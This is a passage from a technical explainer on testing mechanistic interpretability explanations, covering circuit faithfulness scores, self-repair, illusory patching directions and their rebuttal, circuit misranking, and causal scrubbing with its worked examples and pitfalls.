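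The 87 percent reported for IOI is a simple ratio of logit differences, with no empty-circuit term. Omitting that term makes little difference if the empty circuit favours neither name, because its logit difference is then about zero. It matters more for accuracy on a question with two options, where an empty circuit can score 50 percent by chance. If the full model gets 90 percent and the circuit gets 60, the simple ratio is 0.67 but the normalised score is 0.25.

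The score can also be above 1. If the circuit in the first example had a logit difference of 3.8, F would be 3.3 / 3.0 = 1.1. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that lower the logit difference, such as the negative name movers in IOI. A score of 1.1 is as far from the model's behaviour as a score of 0.9, so it is no better.

An average near 1 can hide large errors in both directions. If a circuit scores 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half, it averages 1 without matching the model on any of them. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores varied widely across prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can be this extreme when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it.

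The order of averaging matters for the same reason. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75 and 500 percent, which average to 288 percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gives substantially higher scores for IOI.

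They also repeated the IOI test with other changes. The original test mean-ablated whole heads, leaving each one intact only at the positions in the text where the circuit uses it.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate at every position outside the circuit's heads and ignore which positions the circuit uses | Lower |
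| Calculate the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the answer is the second name | Higher than when it is the first |

Some of these changes test a different claim. Wang and colleagues described the circuit in terms of connections and positions, so ablating connections at those positions is the fairest test of their account. The median score on that test was well over 100 percent. But the number of sentences used to compute the mean is not part of their account, and a good measure should not depend on it much.

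### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because later components may compensate for its loss, as the backup name movers do in IOI. McGrath and colleagues measured this effect while their 7-billion-parameter model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

Researchers compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is the amount a layer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

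When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than usual, and some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't reduce the final logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes self-repair was larger than the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

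Some of this comes from the rescaling step before the final logits, called LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02 after the ablation. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, although no other component has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30 percent of self-repair. The effect was especially strong with zero ablation. In one case, zeroing a head in the last layer raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been increasing it.

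Self-repair makes it hard to interpret an ablation that has little effect. Measuring the direct effect helps, because if a head has a large direct effect and a small total effect, other components probably compensated for its ablation. It doesn't help with early heads that work only through later ones, since these have almost no direct effect to measure.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Patching can also produce the effect a story predicts even when the story is wrong. Researchers often suspect that a model stores a piece of information along one direction in a component's activations, so they patch only that direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B measure how far the activations on inputs A and B extend along it, the patched activation is

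act_B + (p_A − p_B) v

Makelov and colleagues show the danger with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x. Only h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ also holds x but is disconnected, because its weight in the output is 0. h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

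| Patched direction | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two activations have components 5/√2 and 1/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2) × v = (2, 2, 0). The difference between the runs comes entirely from h₁, but the patch also changes h₂, which changes the output. Someone who saw only that the patch worked would conclude that this mix of h₁ and h₂ carries the number through the network.

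They looked for the same effect in the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal to avoid either the first or the second name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect, in this case making GPT-2 small switch to the wrong name. They searched for a direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after layer 8.

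| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average. Patching the learned MLP direction removed nearly half the model's preference for the right name, whereas patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the MLP's output also eliminated most of the effect. This part can be large because the MLP turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions don't affect its output. The residual stream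 direction passed the same check.

In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report finding an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The method therefore fails a null baseline here, since random weights hold nothing the model has learned about names.

They found a stronger version of the effect for facts in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they used DAS to learn a direction that would make the model swap one fact's answer for the other's, such as giving "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. Patching along these directions often worked, but it stopped working when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also proved that, for each such patch, a small permanent change to the MLP's weights has the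 same effect at the patched token. This may explain why other researchers could edit a fact by changing layers that didn't seem to store it.

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common, because it can arise in any unused MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend patching in the residual stream, where the signal cannot bypass the patch, and checking more than the final answer.

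### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it criticises.

Wu and colleagues argue that the test for illusions can reject a genuine direction. In the copying network, even h₃ has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They removed this part and calculated that patching from x = 5 into x = 1 would then give an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

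This calculation uses the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is less than half as long as the original direction. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes the test after all. But the mix of h₁ and h₂ also gives 5, so the test does not distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, where a different choice of coordinates would swap the directions' roles. They argue that in a real model, such a change of coordinates would mean combining activations from different components.

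The reply also criticises the IOI results, in which the learned MLP direction switched only 4.2 percent of answers. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that logit difference can fall by half with almost no change in behaviour, as when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5 to 50.25 percent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the size of the effect still matters, because several components of a circuit often contribute to the same signal. Three components that each removed half the preference would easily change the answer.

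The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. The researchers trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may have found a direction that only produces a particular answer. A direction that represented where landmarks are should also work for other landmarks. The IOI result is less likely to be due to overfitting to particular examples, because the researchers tested that direction on separate data.

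The groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, directions in the residual stream switched about 70 percent of answers and directions in the MLP about 4 percent. The groups disagree about what a successful patch in the MLP means. The MLP may really represent the names' positions along two directions whose effects normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that nearly every such MLP would contain such a hidden pair. In either case, the patch doesn't show that the model uses the direction in ordinary runs. DAS searched for a direction that would produce the predicted effect, so finding one is weak evidence for the prediction.

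Wu and colleagues also found that the position signal is more spread out than the IOI account suggests. No direction in any single layer 8 head switched any answers. The two S-inhibition heads in that layer mattered most, but patching them together switched fewer than 20 percent of answers.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

An imperfect faithfulness score could still be useful for choosing between two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) on four language-model tasks and ten tasks in small models with known mechanisms. For each task, they made alternative circuits of the same size as a known circuit by replacing some of its parts with others.

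They gave each circuit a faithfulness score based on how closely its probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They then used 100 new prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, on one task, a valid answer. A pair of circuits was "misranked" if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts. The table shows how often this happened among the altered circuits for the language-model tasks.

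| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym (predicting the letters of an acronym) | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

The columns for mean and zero ablation are hard to interpret because the researchers always used resample ablation to decide which circuit was worse. Some of the misrankings may show only that circuits rank differently under different ablations. The resample column is better evidence because both measurements used resample ablation.

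The problem was more common among circuits that four automated methods had found. On the language-model tasks, resample ablation misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. The circuits in these misranked pairs differed in performance by an average of only 0.9 to 2 percentage points. Each circuit ran on every test prompt with three different replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Many of the misranked pairs therefore differed by only a few answers, but 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs of altered circuits differed by at least 5 points.

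Geng and colleagues suspected that ablating the rest of the model gives a circuit unfamiliar inputs, and that these disrupt some circuits more than others. They chose 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a combination of signals that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5 percent of the signal groups they had defined, typically the missing inputs to a single component.

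This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to misranking. How much they contribute is less clear, because the search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. The result would be easier to judge if we knew how often the same search would reverse a correct ranking. The researchers also note that the restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself, so restoring them is a way to diagnose the problem rather than a better score.

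### When two circuits seem to match

Researchers also compare circuits to find out whether two models solve a task the same way. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, July 2026) shows that such comparisons can easily mislead. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. In some versions, they required most of the weights to be zero, which makes circuits smaller and easier to inspect.

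Researchers compared an ordinary version of a model with one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero. For each task, they listed the ten heads with the highest scores in each model's circuit and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share eight heads have an index of 8/12, or 0.67. The average was 0.666, so the models seem to use mostly the same heads.

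However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by their order in its list, so it tended to pick the same heads from both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head per comparison. Groups of connections also overlapped little more than expected by chance (0.163 against 0.155).

Some findings held up better. The researchers ranked models by circuit size, using models that had started their final stage of training from different points. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention heads differently. They also ablated the components that appeared in circuits for combined proofs but not in circuits for the simpler proofs that make up the combined ones. In the model where 75 percent of the weights were zero, accuracy on the combined proofs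 fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed above 99 percent. This is better evidence than a general fall in performance, because it shows that these components matter specifically for combining steps. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties and how much overlap they would expect by chance.

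### From importance to function

As with the IOI name movers, an ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region soon sings normally again. The sudden loss disturbs other regions that are still needed for singing, so someone who saw only the first result would overestimate the region's role.

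Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers find out what a part does by stating the operation they think it performs and predicting what an intervention should and should not change. Suppose ablating a head in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The head might have been copying "Mary" or suppressing "John", since ablating it would lower the difference in both cases. Looking at the two logits separately would help to distinguish these accounts. A researcher could also force the head to attend to "John". The logit of "John" should then rise if the head copies the name it attends to, and fall if it suppresses that name.

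## Causal scrubbing

Researchers who test a circuit explanation with separate ablations choose which experiments to run, and they may pick ones the explanation is likely to pass. Causal scrubbing removes most of that choice. The researcher writes the whole explanation in a fixed form, and an algorithm works out which activation swaps should be harmless if the explanation is right. It then makes as many of those swaps as it can at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

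Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to replace case-by-case judgement with an automatic test that someone could rerun after revising an explanation to see whether the revision had helped.

### Two graphs and a map

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts. The first is a graph of the model's real computation, in which arrows show which steps feed into which. The second is a simpler graph of the computation the researcher claims the model performs. The third is a map that links each step in the claimed graph to a different step in the real one. Every arrow in the claimed graph must also exist in the real graph, and the researcher claims that any real step the map leaves out doesn't matter.

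In the example Chan and colleagues use, each input has three numbers and a label, such as (5, 6, 7, True). Parts A, B and C of the model process the numbers, and part D combines their outputs to predict the label. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, and D checks whether at least one of the two is above 3. The third number and part C are supposed to be irrelevant.

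The map doesn't specify which activations of A mean "yes" and which mean "no", so causal scrubbing tests only whether inputs with the same answer to A's question are interchangeable for A.

Researchers may also redraw the real graph, as long as it still gives the same output for every input. For example, they can split a head's output into the part along one direction and the remainder, and claim that only the first part matters.

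### Making the swaps

The inputs (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True) both have a first number above 3. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on the second input can replace its activation on the first without affecting the prediction. If A instead checked whether the first number was above 6, the swap would change its output from no to yes. The hypothesis also allows the swap for D, because both inputs have at least one number above 3, but not for B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not.

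The hypothesis also implies that A ignores the second and third numbers, so A can receive those from any input at all. Likewise, C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making both kinds of swap as it goes:

```
scrub(part, reference):
    if part is the input: return reference
    other = a random example
    for each part P that feeds into this part:
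        if the hypothesis says P matters here:
            match = a random example with the same
                    claimed value for P as reference
            use scrub(P, match) as P's activation
        otherwise:
            use P's activation on other
    return this part's output, given those activations
```

In this example, the reference input is (5, 6, 7, True). The algorithm first draws an input that matches it on D's question. This might be (2, 9, 1, True), where only the second number is above 3. A must then match a "no" and B a "yes". The table shows one possible result, with invented numbers.

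| Part | Numbers it receives | Why the hypothesis allows them | Answer expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 5 | The first number is not above 3, and the others are random | No |
| B | 6, 8, 9 | The second number is above 3, and the others are random | Yes |
| C | 3, 3, 2 | All three are random | Any |
| D | The outputs of A, B and C | | Yes |

Only the original input's label remains, but D should still output yes, and the model should still predict "True". The algorithm repeats this for many references and averages the loss, a penalty that is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. If the hypothesis is accurate, the average loss should be about the same as the original model's.

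### Why the replacements come from other inputs

When researchers say that a part of a model doesn't matter, they usually mean that its output contains no relevant information about the current input, and rarely that the model could run without it. Chan and colleagues use resample ablation because it tests the first claim directly.

Replacing an activation with its mean can move the score in either direction for irrelevant reasons. Suppose a model that predicts numbers gives larger answers when one component is fixed at its mean. Ablating that component will seem to do harm on data where the model already guesses too high, and seem to help on data where it guesses too low.

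Mean ablation can also hide a part that the model uses. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that normally relies on modules M1 and M2 but learned, during training with dropout, to use M3 whenever M2 is switched off. If M2's mean is zero, mean ablation looks like dropout, so M3 takes over and M2 appears unnecessary. Resampling gives the model a normal-looking but wrong signal from M2, and performance falls.

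### A model that checks brackets

The researchers first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 round brackets is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. The model has three layers with two heads each, and is right 99.99 percent of the time on random strings. From earlier work, the researchers already had an account of how it does this, which they divided into three claims:

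- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 checks that no bracket closes before it has opened.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first position in the string, where an earlier head has recorded the overall proportion of opening brackets.
- Head 2.1 uses a separate check of the nesting at each position.

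They scored these claims by "loss recovered":

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss is the model's loss when its answers are randomly paired with the labels of other strings. A hypothesis scores 100 percent if the swaps leave the loss unchanged and 0 percent if they raise it as much as shuffling does. Scores can fall outside this range.

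| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| First claim | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| First and second claims | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| First and third claims | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled labels) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

More specific hypotheses usually score lower because they allow more swaps. Testing the full hypothesis mixes activations from up to 51 different strings in a single run. The hypothesis that everything matters allows no harmful swaps, so it always scores 100 percent. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis also rules a lot out. Chan and colleagues concluded that their account was roughly right about what the three heads do but was missing something about how they do it.

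### The textbook account of induction heads

The second application was to induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences. If "Mr Patel" has already appeared in a text, these heads make "Patel" more likely after the next "Mr". In the textbook account, a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and so records at "Patel" that the token before it was "Mr". At the second "Mr", the induction head attends to the token with that record, "Patel", and raises its logit.

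An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then combines the values from the positions that match. In the simple hypothesis, the induction head's queries and values depend only on the tokens at their own positions, and its keys depend only on the previous-token head.

The researchers tested this on a two-layer model with no MLPs, using web text that ended in tokens after which induction often helps. When they gave the two induction heads activations from an unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

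| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also include the average attention of all first-layer heads to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead of leaving them untouched, treat three of the heads as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

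Each part of the simple account scores better when tested alone than the whole account does. Testing only the values gave a score of 90 percent, whereas scrubbing everything at once gave 35 percent. The researchers also described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the original paper on induction heads and asked them to guess the scores. Their guesses were roughly right, so they did not regard the simple account as complete.

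The researchers found the revisions by studying attention patterns and asking what useful information their swaps might be destroying. For example, they noticed that some first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. A copy gives these heads the same information as the current token, so a simple rule could describe most of what they do. For the third row of the table, they tried several sets of nearby positions and chose the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect.

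### Fitting an explanation to the test

The revised account of induction has some hindsight plausibility, because the researchers used the score to guide their revisions and then reported the final version's score. This is still better than writing a story after the fact in ordinary language. For each version, they had to specify exactly which signals matter, and that determined the swaps used to test it. Luck is also unlikely to explain a rise in the score from 35 to 86 percent.

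The greater risk is that a revision raises the score without adding any understanding. Most of these revisions preserve more of the original information, and a hypothesis that preserves all of it is sure to score 100 percent. A hypothesis that left four heads untouched scored 91 percent but explained almost nothing about what those heads do, so the researchers accepted a score five points lower in exchange for a more specific account.

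Even the final account mainly lists the paths that matter. In these experiments, the claimed graph was a copy of the real one with the supposedly unimportant connections removed, and it had no labels for what each part computes. The 86 percent score therefore supports a claim about where information flows much more than it supports the textbook story about searching and copying. Researchers could reduce the hindsight problem by freezing the revised hypothesis and then scoring it on a different kind of text or on a second model with the same design.

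### What a score of 72 percent means

A score of 72 percent for the full bracket hypothesis seems to mean that it explains nearly three quarters of what the model does. In a comment on the results, one of the researchers pointed out a problem with this reading. Only 26 percent of the test strings were balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 percent would have a loss of

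−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

The program's loss of 0.573 is less than half of the scrubbed model's loss of 1.22. The program would score about 87 percent by the formula for loss recovered, (4.30 − 0.573) / (4.30 − 0.0003), although it explains nothing about the model.

The scale is misleading because the original model is extremely confident. With shuffled labels it is wrong 39 percent of the time, and each confident mistake adds about 11 to the total, which gives the average of 4.30. Almost anything that avoids confident mistakes looks good compared with that average.

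The researcher who raised the problem still thought the hypothesis was informative. The scrubbed model inherits the original's confidence, so its mistakes add a lot to its loss, and the researcher expected that adjusting its confidence would make it do much better than the constant guess. The accuracy figures support this to some extent. The scrubbed model is right 82 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced". The hypothesis therefore captures some of what the model does, but the 72 percent figure does not measure how much.

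Scores from the two applications also can't be compared, because a score of zero corresponds to shuffled labels in the bracket experiments and to disabled induction heads in the induction experiments. A score of 72 percent for brackets is therefore not necessarily better than 35 percent for induction.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote a few months later that his biggest regret about the research was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote in a comment on *Causal Scrubbing*. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95 percent as basically correct, but an explanation with a lower score could be good enough to use or too incomplete to be useful. He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs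 that make the model fail. Shlegeris later gave up on faithful explanations of realistic models, partly because of these results.

### False explanations that pass

A low score is good evidence that something is wrong with a hypothesis, but a high score doesn't show that it is right. If two properties always occur together in the data, swapping inputs that share one also preserves the other, so causal scrubbing can't be used to determine which one the model uses. The problem is milder when the properties usually, but not always, occur together. In the bracket experiments, the researchers first claimed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. This hypothesis scored 88 percent, and nothing about the result showed that it was wrong. The score rose to 93 percent when they added to the hypothesis a check that the string starts with an opening bracket.

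An explanation can also pass causal scrubbing because it leaves out components that make the model worse at the task, such as the negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit. Scrubbing then removes their effect, and the resulting gain in performance can hide losses from other mistakes in the hypothesis.

Chan and colleagues use an imaginary guessing game to show how large such a gain can be. Each question asks for a digit, 0 or 1, that the model has no way to work out. On easy questions, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard questions, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" scores 0. The model guesses on easy questions, averaging 0.5 points, and says "I don't know" on hard ones. If half the questions are hard, it averages 0.25 overall.

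Suppose the hypothesis is that the model outputs the right answer to every hard question. Causal scrubbing can then replace a hard question whose answer is 1 with any question for which the hypothesized output is also 1. Half the time, the replacement is an easy question on which the model guesses 1, and that guess earns 10 points for the original hard question. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 points on hard questions, even though the real model never answers one. Its average on easy questions falls to 0.25, but its overall average rises to about 2.6, ten times that of the real model. A researcher should be suspicious of a score so far above the original, but could easily miss a smaller gain of this kind.

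Random swaps can also help because errors that tend to occur together in a model partly cancel when they are drawn from separate inputs. In one bracket experiment, the loss fell from 0.97 to 0.81 when the researchers drew an attention layer's output separately for each position in the string, although this preserved less of the original computation.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) looked for failures of the method on small artificial programs whose workings were known. The method did well on a program that added four digits in a fixed order. Among the 24 possible orders, hypotheses that were more wrong about the steps generally had a higher scrubbed loss. But the paper also found cases in which a false hypothesis got a perfect score.

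In one of these, the program added up several numbers, the last of which was always +1 or −1, and then mistakenly added 2. Its error was therefore always 2. The false hypothesis was that the program ignores the last number, so causal scrubbing replaced that number at random:

| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | The same | 50% | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
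| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |

The swaps changed the program's answer half the time, but the average error was still 2, so the hypothesis recovered 100 percent of the loss. Looking at the change in each case would have exposed the mistake. Scheurer and colleagues recommend this, especially when the model is not very good at its task, because the changes can cancel out only if some swaps improve its answers.

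Shlegeris defended the use of averages on the grounds that researchers often want to explain why a model does well overall, and a test on individual cases would penalise them for not explaining random noise that doesn't affect overall performance. That is reasonable for a claim about average performance, but it is a poor defence of the claim in this example, which was about how the program adds up its numbers and was false.

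Scheurer and colleagues also show that a correct but general label can mislead. For positive numbers, a program that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y gives the same answer as one that checks whether x is greater than y. If a hypothesis treats the comparison as a single step, either description will pass causal scrubbing. The method can distinguish them only if the hypothesis breaks the comparison into smaller steps.

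### Missing matches and long computations

Causal scrubbing can make a swap only if the data contain another input with exactly the same claimed value. If a hypothesis is very specific, there may be no such input. Chan and colleagues give the example of a text with one name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and another at positions 13, 46 and 234, which is probably unique. The algorithm could then replace the input only with itself, and that part of the hypothesis would pass without being tested. Continuous quantities cause the same problem, because two inputs may have nearly the same value but almost never exactly the same one. Researchers can get around this by writing new inputs that match or by allowing approximate matches, but approximate matching requires them to decide how close the values must be.

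The algorithm can also be slow because it visits a part once for every path the hypothesis traces from that part to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. In GPT-2 small, information can pass through or skip each of the 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, paths even without counting attention heads separately. A hypothesis that names only a few important paths is much faster to test, and an explanation of everything the model does would be the slowest.

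### Letting an opponent choose

To deal with false explanations, Chan and colleagues propose adding an opponent who tries to make the hypothesis more specific in ways that change its score. A swap is then allowed only if both the original hypothesis and the opponent's additions permit it. If the hypothesis leaves out the negative name movers, the opponent can add them. Swaps must then preserve their signal, so the logit difference falls, showing that the original score was too high.

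The researchers had not worked out how to do this in general. An opponent may want to divide the model's computation into different steps than the original hypothesis does, and there may be no way to combine the two graphs. They also expected that explanations that survived this process might be too complicated for people to understand.

In the comments on the pitfalls post, readers discussed a harsher version, in which an opponent chooses the worst replacement that the hypothesis allows. For the program that adds 2 by mistake, adding conditions to the random swaps wouldn't expose the false hypothesis, because a change from +1 to −1 would still be exactly as common as the reverse. But an opponent who always replaced the last number with +1 would raise the average error from 2 to 3. However, the worst case may be a poor measure of how wrong a hypothesis is overall.

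*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a similar idea. It divides a model's weights into small components and estimates how important each one is for each token. The less important a component is, the more of it the method should be able to remove without changing the result. There are too many combinations of removals to try them all, so the method tries some at random and also searches for ones that change the result as much as possible. This search is a much more severe test than random removal of whether the components are unimportant, but it doesn't test whether a label correctly describes what a component computes.

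### Differences from interchange interventions

Researchers in causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model accurately describes a more detailed one, test explanations in a similar way. They use interchange interventions, the swaps that Méloux and colleagues made in the XOR network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) includes causal scrubbing in this theory as a form of ablation.

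Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions differ mainly in which swaps they make. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave every claimed value unchanged, while interchange interventions also make swaps that should change the answer. In the three-number example, a researcher might run the model on (5, 1, 7), give A its activation from (2, 1, 7), and check that D's answer changes from yes to no. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap. If an explanation claims that every step passes the whole input along, causal scrubbing has no informative swaps to make and always accepts it, whereas interchange interventions can reject it.

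Causal scrubbing is stricter in another way, because it gives each path through the model its own copy of the input. Suppose the input reaches the output through parts B and C, and B also feeds into C. If ordinary swaps replace the activations of both B and C, the output depends on at most two inputs. Causal scrubbing can use a different input for each of three paths: the one through B alone, the one through C alone and the one through both. This can reveal dependencies that ordinary swaps miss, but it can also make the amount of computation grow quickly.

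The usual scores also differ. Interchange intervention accuracy scores each swap separately, so better results on some inputs can't cancel out worse results on others, as they can in an average loss. Researchers can make these choices independently. For example, they could keep the separate copies of the input and still score each swap individually.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers seem to mention causal scrubbing more often than they run it in full. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists it and interchange interventions as popular ways to check causal claims. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents it as a way to validate explanations of networks used in medical statistics. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tells its automated researchers to test each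 hypothesis with a causal experiment and suggests activation patching, mean ablation or interchange interventions, but doesn't mention causal scrubbing.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained with most of their weights set to zero. It takes causal scrubbing as the standard its explanations should ideally meet and reports that the circuits do not fully meet it. For example, if a part of the model stands for a yes-or-no property, the exact size of its activation shouldn't matter. When the researchers forced each part to take one of only two values, the circuits still worked on some tasks but not on others.

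They also found it much harder to replace irrelevant activations with ones from random text than with their mean, so they used the mean. They argue that this is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, since unfamiliar activations should hurt performance more often than they improve it. They also showed that removing the circuit destroys the model's performance. They acknowledge that this check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example, a circuit made of M1 and M3 would pass both tests, even though the model normally uses M2.

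Shlegeris had already noted that little work built on the method. He gave three likely reasons: it is fairly annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers pay little attention to whether explanations are faithful. In his view, the explanations look bad because they are unimpressive, and Redwood's attempt to apply the method to IOI gave mediocre results. Another researcher replied that the method had been used with some success on very small models, including models that do modular arithmetic. The incentive Shlegeris describes is a serious problem for any voluntary test, because a researcher with a convincing story has little to gain from an experiment that will probably give it a low score.

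## Predicting behaviour the explanation was not built on

Researchers who revise an explanation until its causal scrubbing score rises are still fitting it to results they have seen. If they write down a prediction before anyone knows the result, they can no longer adjust the explanation to match it.

How much a successful prediction is worth depends on how likely it was to succeed anyway. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

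likelihood ratio = (chance of success if the explanation is true) / (chance of success if it is false)

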